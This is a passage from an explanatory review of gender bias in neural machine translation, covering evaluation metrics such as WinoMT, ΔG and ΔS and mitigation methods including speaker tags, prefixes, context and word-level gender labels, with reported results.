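# Reducing gender bias in neural machine translation: earlier methods, their reported effects, and the comparison with large language models

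## Why translation systems get gender wrong and how it is measured

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Its gender bias is a pattern of errors in which systems give people the wrong grammatical gender, or choose a gender when the source text doesn't specify one. They use masculine forms far too often, while feminine forms tend to appear with jobs such as nurse and housekeeper. Researchers have studied the problem for over a decade and have tried many ways of correcting it since 2018.

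In an early complaint, published in *Nature*, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger (2014) wrote that Google Translate repeatedly used "he" for her in translations of Spanish newspaper interviews she had given. She had described the problem to Google and several language-processing experts at a Harvard workshop in 2012, and after listening for about 20 minutes they answered, "We can fix that!" She attributed the error to "he" being more common than "she" on the web.

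Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) returned to that promise in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*. They reviewed 133 papers, 51 of which proposed a remedy, and concluded that a definitive solution was still missing. They give the Finnish example "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja", in which the pronoun "hän" can mean either "he" or "she". In February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated this as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, make similar mistakes. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) show examples from September 2025 in which ChatGPT translated English sentences into Italian. It used the feminine "la governante" for a housekeeper called "he" in the English, and the masculine "il contadino" for a farmer called "she".

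### How a neural system writes a translation

Most of the remedies are for neural machine translation (NMT), which replaced phrase-based statistical systems in the years after Schiebinger's complaint. An NMT system learns from sentence pairs, each made up of a source sentence and its translation. The number of pairs varies widely. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained their English-German system on about 17.5 million pairs and their English-Hebrew system on 185,000.

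The usual design has two parts. An encoder converts the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Each vector also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so the vector for "doctor" can in principle contain a trace of a "she" that comes six words later. A decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At every step it computes a probability for each item in its vocabulary, given the source sentence *x* and the words it has already written:

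$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each word in the reference translations. This objective has no separate term for gender. The probability of a feminine article, like that of any other word, depends on the contexts in which it appeared in the training pairs.

To translate a new sentence, the system looks for the output with the highest total probability. It normally does this by beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial translations (four, in Saunders and Byrne's systems) and extends them all in parallel. This can turn a moderate gender imbalance in the data into a near-total one in the translations. Suppose a network gives the masculine form of "doctor" a probability of 0.7 and the feminine 0.3. If the system drew words at random according to these probabilities, about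 three translations in ten would be feminine. Because it searches for the most probable output instead, almost none will be. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), cites evidence that beam search, unlike random sampling, skews output towards the more frequent masculine pronouns.

### Sentences with a gender cue and sentences without

How often the problem arises depends on the source and target languages. In genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish, only a few words (mostly for family members and forms of address) mark gender. English marks it on pronouns and some nouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, German, Hebrew and Arabic, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must agree with it. Savoldi and colleagues illustrate the range with "He/She is a good friend". The Turkish version, "O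 iyi bir arkadaş", doesn't mark gender, while the Spanish version marks it on the pronoun, article, adjective and noun. A system that translates "a good friend" into Spanish therefore has to choose a masculine or feminine form, whether or not the English indicates the person's gender.

Sometimes it does. Saunders and Byrne use the sentence "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." A human translator who takes "she" to be the doctor will write "die Ärztin", the German for a female doctor. "Der Arzt", the masculine form, is an error, and the information needed to avoid it is in the sentence. (A pedant could object that "she" might be the nurse. Savoldi and colleagues concede in their 2025 review that sentences of this type are open to more than one reading.)

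The sentence "The doctor had been busy" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so both German forms are correct, and better handling of the sentence can't determine which one is meant. Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and translators into five grammatical gender languages made the character a man in some versions and a woman in others. When the source is ambiguous, a system can draw on information from outside the sentence, show more than one translation, or use neutral wording. When the source contains a gender cue, the system needs to use it. A method that works well for one of these problems may not help with the other.

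Whether a person's gender is ambiguous also depends on how much text the system receives. "The librarian is then run over by a car" is ambiguous on its own, but not if the sentence before it calls the same person "he". In *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) built a test set from Wikipedia sentences for eight target languages, part of which has the gender cue in an earlier sentence. On that part, three commercial systems got the gender right between 50.5% (Arabic) and 61.3% (Hindi) of the time, not much better than chance.

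Ambiguous sentences have no single correct gender, so researchers measure how often a system produces each one. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) tested Google Translate in April 2018 by putting 1,019 job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages, such as the Finnish "hän on ...", and translating them into English. Male pronouns appeared in 58.9% of the results and female pronouns in 11.8%. Most of the rest had a neutral pronoun or none that the researchers could extract. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the figures were 71.6% male and 4.2% female.

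Prates and colleagues tested whether the translations were more skewed toward men than the American workforce, rather than whether they were evenly split, and found that they mostly were. Women held 72.2% of office and administrative jobs, but the translations used female pronouns for these jobs only 11.0% of the time. In the life, physical and social sciences, women held 47.4% of jobs and the translations used female pronouns 5.9% of the time. Construction was slightly skewed the other way, with 3.0% women and 8.6% female pronouns. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by source language. Translations from Malay used male pronouns 88.4% of the time and female pronouns 3.8%, compared with 56.6% and 34.4% for Finnish, while those from Basque mostly used neutral pronouns. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) also compares translations out of Basque with official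 job statistics.

### Where the errors come from

Schiebinger's explanation, that masculine words are more common, fits many training sets fairly well. Saunders and Byrne found that 11 to 12% of the English sentences in each of their three training sets contained a gendered word such as "he", "she", "man" or "woman". Masculine sentences outnumbered feminine ones by 2.4 to 1 in the English-German data and by 1.8 to 1 in the English-Hebrew data, which came from TED talks.

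Their English-Spanish data, drawn from United Nations documents, had a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, yet the system trained on it produced masculine forms over feminine ones by more than six to one on a test of occupation words. The near-balance came largely from phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which do not contain feminine forms of occupation words such as "engineer". A system apparently needs to see feminine forms of the words it will later have to inflect, and an equal count of pronouns does not guarantee that it will.

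Another cause is stereotyped pairings in the training data. If "doctor" has mostly appeared with masculine forms and "nurse" with feminine ones, the system may choose a gender from the occupation word even when a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence contradicts it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested this by taking English sentences that already contained a gendered pronoun and adding "pretty" to the nouns for women and "handsome" to those for men. Google Translate's accuracy on the person's gender rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. The adjective is redundant, since the pronoun already settles the gender, but its stereotyped association matches the correct gender. It is also right next to the noun, which may account for some of the gain. Stanovsky and colleagues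 acknowledge that this is not a practical remedy, because someone must first work out whom the pronoun refers to.

Stereotypes and the masculine default are separate tendencies that can conflict or reinforce each other. They conflict for a male nurse, because the stereotype favors the feminine form, while both favor the masculine for a female mechanic. As one would expect from this, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that encoder-decoder systems often use the masculine form instead of the feminine when "she" refers to someone in a stereotypically male job.

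Gender errors can also arise because each word the decoder writes depends on the words it has already written. Saunders and Byrne give the example "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." Their unmodified German system translated "the developer" as "den Entwickler", a male developer, and then "she" as "er", meaning "he". The English pronoun was unambiguous, but "er" is the pronoun that fits German grammar after a masculine noun. The result is a fluent, consistent sentence about a man, so a reader who knows no English cannot tell that it is wrong.

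### WinoMT, a test for sentences with a cue

To compare remedies, most researchers adopted WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky and colleagues released in 2019. It consists of 3,888 English sentences from two earlier test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which were built to check whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence has two people, identified by their roles, and one pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The person to whom the pronoun refers is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Most of the sentences are also labelled as either stereotypical, meaning that the pairing of job and gender matches US labour statistics (a female nurse), or anti-stereotypical, meaning that it goes against them (a female doctor).

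The test runs in three steps.

1. The system under test translates all the sentences into, say, Spanish.
2. An alignment program matches English words to Spanish ones, in order to find the translation of "the doctor".
3. A morphological analyser, a program that identifies grammatical forms, determines whether that translation is masculine or feminine. "La doctora" counts as correct here and "el doctor" as an error.

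The method needs no human translation for comparison, which made it easy to cover eight target languages at once. But the score depends on two pieces of software, either of which can be wrong. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples from every system and language. The automatic results matched the human judgments 87% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some of the errors come from features of the target languages. The male and female words for "baker" look identical in Hebrew without vowel marks, the French and Italian article "l'" is the same for both genders, and the French "soldat" (soldier) has no feminine form.

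### Gender accuracy, ΔG, ΔS and BLEU

Gender accuracy is the percentage of test sentences in which the translation gives the person the correct gender. A translation whose gender the software cannot detect counts as an error. The total evidently includes the 240 neutral sentences, since the masculine and feminine scores that Manna and colleagues report add up to their overall figures only if those sentences are counted. A system that produces only masculine and feminine forms therefore cannot score above about 94%.

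ΔG measures the gap between the genders. It is the F1 score on masculine entities minus the F1 score on feminine ones. F1 combines precision (of the people whom the system made masculine, how many should have been?) with recall (of the people who should have been masculine, how many were?):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ΔS measures reliance on stereotypes. Saunders and Byrne define it as accuracy on stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues used F1 scores for this gap too, so ΔS figures from different papers are not always strictly comparable. The goal for both gaps is zero.

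It is dangerous to look at any of these numbers alone, and a small example makes the point. Take 100 sentences, 50 masculine and 50 feminine, with half of each group stereotypical. A system that always writes the masculine gets 50 right. Its masculine recall is 1 and its masculine precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 66.7 on a scale of 100. Its feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG is 66.7. But it gets exactly half of the stereotypical sentences right and exactly half of the anti-stereotypical ones, so ΔS is 0. By that measure a system that has abolished women is free of bias. The same arithmetic for some other simple strategies gives:

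| Strategy | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 66.7 | 0 |
| Always the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A real system can come close to always choosing the masculine. Saunders and Byrne's English-Spanish system produced six masculine forms for every feminine one, and had an accuracy of 49.6%, a ΔG of 36.7 and a ΔS of only 2.0. Because ΔS can be low even when a system strongly favours the masculine, they recommend reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs alongside it. Manna and colleagues use two further measures: minimal pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only when both the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence are right, and prior bias, the gender a system defaults to when the source contains no cue.

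BLEU scores overall translation quality from 0 to 100, based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Since WinoMT has no references, researchers compute BLEU on a separate, general test set to check whether reducing gender bias has made translations worse overall. BLEU barely reflects gender errors. In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) built MuST-SHE, a set of roughly 1,000 segments of TED talks per language pair in which at least one neutral English word needs a gendered form in Italian or French. For each reference translation, they wrote a second one with every gendered word switched to the wrong gender. One of their English-Italian systems scored 24.1 BLEU against the correct references and 22.4 against the wrong ones. The gap is small because only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words in the set carry gender.

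BLEU becomes more informative when the source sentences come in matched pairs. Currey and colleagues scored commercial translations of Wikipedia passages that were identical except for the person's gender. The masculine versions scored 9.6 points higher on average, though Arabic showed almost no gap. A German speaker checked a sample of the sentences with the largest gaps and found that most of the paired translations differed in quality in places unrelated to gender.

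WinoMT gave the field a common way to measure gender bias, but it has limits that its creators acknowledge. Its sentences are artificial and similar to one another, and a system could probably learn to pass the test without improving elsewhere. It covers little besides occupations. Good scores are also a poor guide to the burden on users. *What the Harm?* (2024) found that existing bias measures fail to reflect the extra work people do to correct feminine translations.

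### The scores in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on WinoMT. The table below gives their results for German, Spanish and Hebrew, the languages in which Saunders and Byrne later tested their remedies. Each column is one system.

| Language and measure | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator | Amazon Translate | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, gender accuracy | 59.4% | 74.1% | 62.4% | 48.6% |
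| German, ΔG | 12.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 34.5 |
| German, ΔS | 12.5 | 30.2 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Spanish, gender accuracy | 53.1% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Spanish, ΔG | 23.4 | 36.8 | 15.4 | 46.3 |
| Spanish, ΔS | 21.3 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 15.0 |
| Hebrew, gender accuracy | 53.7% | 48.1% | 50.5% | 46.6% |
| Hebrew, ΔG | 7.9 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Hebrew, ΔS | 37.8 | 32.9 | 47.3 | 24.5 |

German was the easiest target language for three of the four systems, perhaps because it resembles English, but even there accuracy was only 48.6% to 74.1%. Accuracy was much lower for Italian and Russian, with no system above 43%. Two academic models did no better than the commercial ones, at 49.4% for French and 52.5% for German.

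A system that made everyone masculine would score 47.0% on the full set (1,826 of 3,888), which is a useful baseline for these numbers. Of the 31 commercial scores that Stanovsky and colleagues report across the eight languages, 15 fall below it. Undetected genders explain some of this and would also lower the all-masculine system's score, but real systems often did little better than one that ignored the pronoun.

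The gaps distinguish the systems better than accuracy does. Microsoft's German output was the most accurate in the table and had a ΔG of exactly 0.0, meaning it did equally well on masculine and feminine people overall. Yet it did 30.2 points better when the job matched the stereotype than when it didn't. In all three languages, SYSTRAN had the smallest ΔS but also the lowest accuracy and the largest ΔG. One would expect this pattern from a system that relies so heavily on masculine forms that stereotypes have less effect on its output.

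## Telling the system who is speaking or what was said before

Ordinary speech often contains no gender cue. The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but a translator working into French must choose between "je suis heureux" and "je suis heureuse". Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by giving the system a label for the speaker, a few added words, the speaker's voice or the preceding sentence.

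### A tag for the speaker

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, built what they believed was the first NMT system with information about the speaker. Their main obstacle was data, since a network can learn what a gender label means only from sentence pairs that have one. They used Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings that identifies the speaker of each paragraph. By matching the speakers' names to an existing list of members with predicted genders, they labelled sentences in 20 language pairs, from about 252,000 for English-Hungarian to 1.44 million for English-French. Men spoke 67% of the English-French sentences.

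Before training, the researchers put a tag giving the speaker's gender in front of every English sentence, so that one speech begins "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". They left the translations unchanged. The network processes the tag like any other word, with its own vector, which the encoder can combine with the vectors for the rest of the sentence. Users of the trained system add the tag in the same way.

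A little probability shows why this should help. Without a tag, the system has to learn a blend of what women and men say:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{F} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{F}) + p(\text{M} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{M})$$

If men spoke two thirds of the sentences in the training data that begin "I am happy that", a well-trained system gives "heureux" a probability of about 0.67, and beam search picks it nearly every time. With speaker-gender tags, the system learns separate probabilities for male and female speakers, so the probability of "heureuse" should be close to 1 after the tag for a woman.

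Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained one system with tags and one without for each of ten languages, and scored them on 2,000 randomly chosen sentences. They expected the tag to help most with the first five languages in the table, in which adjectives and even verb forms can agree with the speaker's gender.

| Target language | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
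| Spanish | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Greek | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Italian | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Danish | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| German | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |
| Swedish | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Dutch | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |

*Statistically significant, p < 0.05.

Only French shows a large gain. The other changes are small and don't closely match whether a language marks the speaker's gender. Danish gained slightly more than Italian, although Danish words don't agree with the speaker's gender, and Spanish lost a little. Each language had only one training run of each kind, so some of these differences are probably noise.

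Even the French gain is only partly about gender. Men's sentences gained 1.13 points, almost as much as women's (1.22), but correcting masculine defaults should hardly have changed men's sentences, because the default was already right for them. The difference was larger in sentences containing "I", where women's sentences gained 1.25 points and men's 0.66.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that the tag also affects word choice. In their French data, "crois" (a fairly confident "believe") is the 303rd most common word among men and the 373rd among women, while the more tentative "pense" ("think") ranks about the same for both. They treat the tag's effect on word choice as a benefit because it brings the output closer to the reference translations. It could also be a drawback, since someone who asks only for feminine endings may get a less assertive verb as well.

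They did not count how often the tagged systems got the gender right. In one of their examples, a woman's "heureux" is corrected to "heureuse". In another, the tagged system still describes a woman with the masculine form of "embarrassed".

### Putting "She said to them:" in front

Tagging requires labelled data and a trainable system, and most people who use machine translation have neither. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) describes a way to give gender information to an already trained system without changing it, and tests the method on Google Translate. At the time, Google translated "I work as a doctor" into Hebrew with the masculine verb "oved", and "I work as a nurse" with the feminine "ovedet".

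Their method relies on the system's existing ability to connect pronouns within a sentence. In Hebrew, "I am nice" is "ani nehmad" if a man says it and "ani nehmada" if a woman does.

1. A script puts "She said:" before the sentence, so the system receives "She said: I am nice".
2. The system translates all of it, giving something like "hi amra: ani nehmada". The "I" now refers to "she", so the adjective takes its feminine form.
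3. The script deletes everything up to the colon, which leaves "ani nehmada".

The colon keeps the added words grammatically separate from the original sentence, so the script can remove them without having to repair the rest. The Hebrew output kept this structure in 99.8% of the researchers' examples. A longer prefix, "She said to them:", also indicates that "you" is plural, another distinction that Hebrew makes and English doesn't.

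For a realistic test, Moryossef and colleagues translated 1,244 sentences from a stand-up show by the comedian Sarah Silverman, one at a time, and compared the results with the Hebrew subtitles. Adding "She said to them:" before each sentence raised BLEU from 18.67 to 20.97. "He said to them:" also raised it, to 19.50, even though the gender was wrong. They think the word "said" leads the system towards a more conversational style, which suits a comedy monologue. "I said to them:", which gives no gender, reached 20.23, so by that comparison the speaker's gender accounts for only about 0.7 of the 2.3-point gain.

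A more direct check, using a program that analyses Hebrew grammar, gave better evidence. Google's unaided translations used far fewer feminine verbs with "I" than the subtitles did. The "She said" prefixes brought the share much closer to that in the subtitles, though still below it, while the "He said" prefixes made it lower than in the unaided translations.

The method is less dependable in other languages. Moryossef and colleagues tested one sentence in each of ten languages, and the prefix produced both correct forms in six: Hebrew, Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian and Polish. In Portuguese, Russian and Catalan, both versions were masculine. In Czech, both were feminine, perhaps because the test sentence was "I gave her the flower". One sentence per language is very little evidence, but it shows that a prefix can fail without any warning to the user.

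They also tested the prefix on the French test sets from Vanmassenhove and colleagues. It added 0.62 BLEU for male speakers and 0.93 for female speakers, compared with 1.13 and 1.22 for the tag. Google's system scored higher overall than the tagged one, as expected given its different training data.

### Speaker gender in speech translation

When the input is speech, the speaker's voice may provide the information that a gender label would otherwise supply. A traditional "cascade" system transcribes the audio and then translates the text, so the voice is lost before translation. A direct system translates the audio itself. Bentivogli and colleagues found in 2020 that direct systems can use the voice to choose the gender of words that refer to the speaker, although they still favour masculine forms.

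Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, argue against relying on the voice. Pitch is a poor guide for children, who are hard to distinguish from women, and for people with vocal impairments. For transgender speakers it may point to the wrong gender altogether. What a translator needs to know, on their view, is which grammatical forms the speaker accepts. So they looked up 2,294 speakers on the TED website and recorded by hand whether each profile used "he" or "she". (They left out the very few speakers with "they", partly because the human translations had no consistent neutral forms for them.)

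They then compared three designs for English into Italian and French. The base system received only the audio, and the second also received a gender tag. The third used two systems, one fine-tuned on women's talks and the other on men's, and the user chose between them. The test covered words that refer to the speaker, such as "stata" or "stato" in the Italian for "I've never been there". Gender accuracy here means the share of correct forms among the words that the system produced in either gender.

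| Words tested | Base system | One system with a tag | Two specialised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, feminine | 33.6% | 69.8% | 79.8% |
| Italian, masculine | 80.5% | 63.7% | 95.1% |
| French, feminine | 32.3% | 65.8% | 79.3% |
| French, masculine | 79.6% | 75.0% | 93.8% |

Specialised systems raised overall gender accuracy in Italian from about 56% to 87%, with no significant change in BLEU, but they require maintaining two systems. The single tagged system is more convenient but much less effective, and it made men's translations worse, with masculine accuracy in Italian falling by almost 17 points. These percentages leave out around 40% of the gendered words in the test, because the systems worded those passages differently from the reference. When Gaido and colleagues examined a sample of these alternatives, about two thirds were good translations.

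Gaido and colleagues also tested the systems with men's recordings labelled feminine and women's recordings labelled masculine. The tagged system's output matched the label only 38% to 56% of the time. The specialised systems' output matched it about 94% of the time for women's recordings labelled masculine, but only 65% (Italian) and 60% (French) of the time for men's recordings labelled feminine. Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems rely only on the gender they are given. That seems too strong for the feminine system, which did 15 to 20 points better on women's recordings. Transgender women with low voices might therefore still get masculine forms too often.

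The base system's masculine default came partly from being trained to imitate a text translation system that had a much higher BLEU score but got only 16% of feminine words right. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes the same problem in large systems, which often learn from machine-translated text. Its remedy is to have an LLM correct the training translations to match the speaker's gender, then fine-tune the speech system on them so that it can pick the gender from the audio. This reduces the need for labels but makes the system rely on the speaker's voice again.

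In *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) instead added language models to a system already in use, to control the speaker's gender without retraining. They argued that the choice of gender should follow the speaker's preference. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci and colleagues found that traditional encoder-decoder speech systems capture the speaker's gender from the voice, but that not every kind of model does.

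In September 2026, the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), a tool that corrects translations from English speech into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Verbs in these languages can show the speaker's gender. In Hindi, for example, "I went" ends in "gaya" if a man says it and "gayi" if a woman does. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), HGAST detects the speaker's gender from the voice, works out which verb form the sentence needs, uses a controlled language model to substitute words, and checks that the meaning and grammar are intact. Like the "She said" prefix, HGAST leaves the original translation system unchanged.

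According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers was up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These are the best results reported in an official announcement, so they are weak evidence of typical performance, and they aren't comparable with the figures for Italian and French. The objection to inferring gender from voice applies fully here. If the first step misjudges a speaker's gender, the later steps can turn a correct verb into a wrong one.

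### Using the previous sentence

A context-aware system also receives one or more neighbouring sentences, so it can use gender cues from outside the sentence it is translating. Basta, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2020), in *Towards Mitigating Gender Bias in a decoder-based Neural Machine Translation model*, added the previous sentence and information about the speaker, and reported improvements of 1 BLEU point and 5% in WinoMT accuracy. The WinoMT result is a little surprising because the test sentences stand alone and already contain their gender cue, so the system presumably became better at using cues in general. In her doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing*, Basta concludes that added context can reduce bias but that some cases require changes to the model itself.

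In *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) trained English-to-German and English-to-French systems that also read the preceding English sentence. They tested them on the part of MT-GenEval where that sentence contains the gender cue. The main test measures how often a system assigns a higher probability to a correct translation than to a copy with the wrong gender. With context, accuracy on feminine forms rose from 16.4% to 47.1% in German and from 14.2% to 42.1% in French.

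The scores were lower when the systems had to write their own translations. Even with context, only 22.9% of the German translations about women had the correct feminine form and no wrong one, up from 4.9% without it. Another 47.8% contained a wrong form. Gete and Etchegoyhen then broke down the results of the main test by the stereotype attached to each job.

| Person and job | German, no context | German, with context | French, no context | French, with context |
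|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, stereotypically female job | 17.3% | 56.0% | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| Woman, stereotypically male job | 18.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% | 30.9% |
| Man, stereotypically female job | 88.7% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Man, stereotypically male job | 97.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Accuracy for women improved in both kinds of job, but it improved more in jobs that fit the stereotype. The gap between the two grew from almost nothing to 16 points in German and from about 13 points to 18 in French. Average accuracy can therefore improve while bias, measured here as the difference between groups, grows.

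A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a system adds up evidence and writes the feminine form whenever the total is above zero. The masculine default counts for −3, a stereotypically female job for +1, a stereotypically male job for −1, and a "she" in the previous sentence for +2.5. Without context, a female nurse scores −2 and a female mechanic −4, so both come out masculine and there is no gap between them. With context, the nurse scores +0.5 and comes out feminine, while the mechanic scores −1.5 and stays masculine. The stereotype affects the scores in both cases, but without context the masculine default is strong enough to hide it. Gete and Etchegoyhen didn't test this explanation, though it fits their German results.

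Whether bias grew overall depends on how it is measured. For men, the gap between the two kinds of job shrank in both languages, from 8.7 points to 4.0 in German and from 10.0 to 0.7 in French. A measure similar to ΔS that gives all four groups equal weight rises from 4.0 to 10.0 in German but falls slightly in French, from 11.3 to 9.6. The claim that context amplifies stereotypes is thus well supported for women in this experiment, but less so for men and women combined.

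Context can also do harm when it contains no gender cue. Gete and Etchegoyhen translated parliamentary text from Basque, which doesn't mark gender in these sentences, into Spanish. Adding the previous Basque sentence left overall accuracy at 50%, but accuracy rose from 90% to 98% on masculine forms and fell from 10% to 2% on feminine forms. They suspected that the extra sentence made the political setting more obvious, and that the system associated this setting with men. When they instead added a sentence from a TED talk, also without a gender cue, feminine accuracy rose to 12%, which supports their explanation.

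### What a speaker label leaves unsolved

A gender label is useful only if someone knows the correct gender. Parliaments and TED publish information about their speakers, but a person who pastes an anonymous message into a translation website may not know who wrote it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that such information is often expensive or unavailable. Gender instructions in LLM prompts also depend on it.

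Supplying a label also doesn't remove the underlying bias. In Moryossef and colleagues' experiment, the prefix "I said", which leaves the gender open, produced about the same share of feminine verbs as no prefix. Users who don't know about the option, or choose not to use it, still get the masculine default.

Even a correct speaker label may not affect every word it should. Given "As a researcher, a professor" from a woman, the tagged and specialised systems of Gaido and colleagues both produced the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur". A speaker label also doesn't give the gender of other people. If a woman says "I told the doctor that I was tired", the tag indicates which form of "tired" to use, but not which form of "doctor". Giving the two people different genders requires tags on individual words, because a single tag applies to the whole sentence.

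## Marking the gender of each word in the source sentence

Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, trained translation systems to read a gender label on every source word, so that two people in one sentence can be labelled with different genders. Their opening example is "The secretary asked for details." A Latvian translator has to choose between the masculine "sekretārs" and the feminine "sekretāre", but the English sentence doesn't give the secretary's gender. They argue that finding out a person's gender and translating it correctly are separate tasks. The translation system only has to learn to follow a label when one is provided, and the label can come from a user, a profile, an earlier sentence or another program.

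### Copying gender from the translation to the source

Vanmassenhove and colleagues had to find out who gave each speech before they could train a system with speaker tags. Gender labels for words are easier to obtain because the translations in the training data already show grammatical gender. Stafanovičs and colleagues produced these labels in three steps.

1. A morphological tagger marks each word of the translation as feminine (F), masculine (M), neuter (N) or unknown (U). Words without a gender also get U.
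2. An alignment program matches the source words to their translations.
3. Each source word receives the label of its translation.

Suppose the training data pair "The engineer repaired the roof" with a German sentence about a woman. The labels would be:

| English | The | engineer | repaired | the | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Die | Ingenieurin | reparierte | das | Dach |
| Label | F | F | U | N | N |

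The network reads the labels as a second stream of input beside the words. It has a vector of 512 numbers for each word (or piece of a word), and it learns a further vector of 8 numbers for each label. The encoder receives the two joined end to end:

$$e_i = [\,w_i \,;\, g_i\,], \qquad w_i \in \mathbb{R}^{512},\; g_i \in \mathbb{R}^{8}$$

Many of these labels are on words that don't refer to people. "Roof", for example, is labelled neuter only because its German translation, "Dach", is neuter. Stafanovičs and colleagues still expected such labels to be useful in training, because they narrow down the choice of word. "Injury" can be translated into Latvian as the feminine "trauma" or the masculine "ievainojums". The training data therefore has informative labels throughout, not just in the few sentences about female engineers.

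A network that relies on labels could do badly without them, so the researchers trained it on two copies of the data, one with every label set to U. In the labelled copy, they replaced the labels of randomly chosen words with U, a technique called dropout. The label for "engineer" might change from F to U while the label for "roof" stays N, and the network then has to predict "Ingenieurin" from the rest of the sentence.

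### One WinoMT sentence from start to finish

When someone uses the system, there is no finished translation from which to copy the gender labels, so Stafanovičs and colleagues used a coreference resolver, a program that works out which words refer to the same person. In the WinoMT sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation," for example, the resolver should link "her" to "the doctor."

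1. The resolver groups "the doctor" with "her".
2. Because the group contains a feminine pronoun, a script labels "doctor" F. "Nurse" is outside the group and gets U.
3. The translation system reads the words and labels together. If it follows the F, the German begins "Die Ärztin bat ...". For the nurse it has no instruction, so it will probably write the feminine "die Krankenschwester", as it would have done anyway.

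If the resolver links "her" to the nurse instead, "nurse" gets the label F and "doctor" gets U. The translation system will then probably produce "Der Arzt bat die Krankenschwester ...", the same stereotyped translation as before, even though it followed the labels correctly.

The method also assumes that a word's grammatical gender matches the gender of the person it refers to. This is usually true of job titles, but the German word "die Person", for example, is feminine whatever the person's gender.

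### Results with correct and with predicted labels

Stafanovičs and colleagues translated from English into five languages, and trained a second Latvian system on a larger collection owned by Tilde, the language technology company where they worked. They tested each system with the correct labels from WinoMT and with labels from two free resolvers, AllenNLP's and Hugging Face's. The table gives gender accuracy on WinoMT. The baseline is a system trained without labels.

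| Target language (sentence pairs) | Baseline | Correct labels | AllenNLP labels | Hugging Face labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (64.1 million) | 66.7% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 77.6% |
| French (39.1 million) | 48.6% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 67.8% |
| Russian (25.0 million) | 32.3% | 55.9% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Latvian, Tilde data (22.7 million) | 42.0% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 46.2% |
| Latvian, public data (4.5 million) | 27.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 38.6% |
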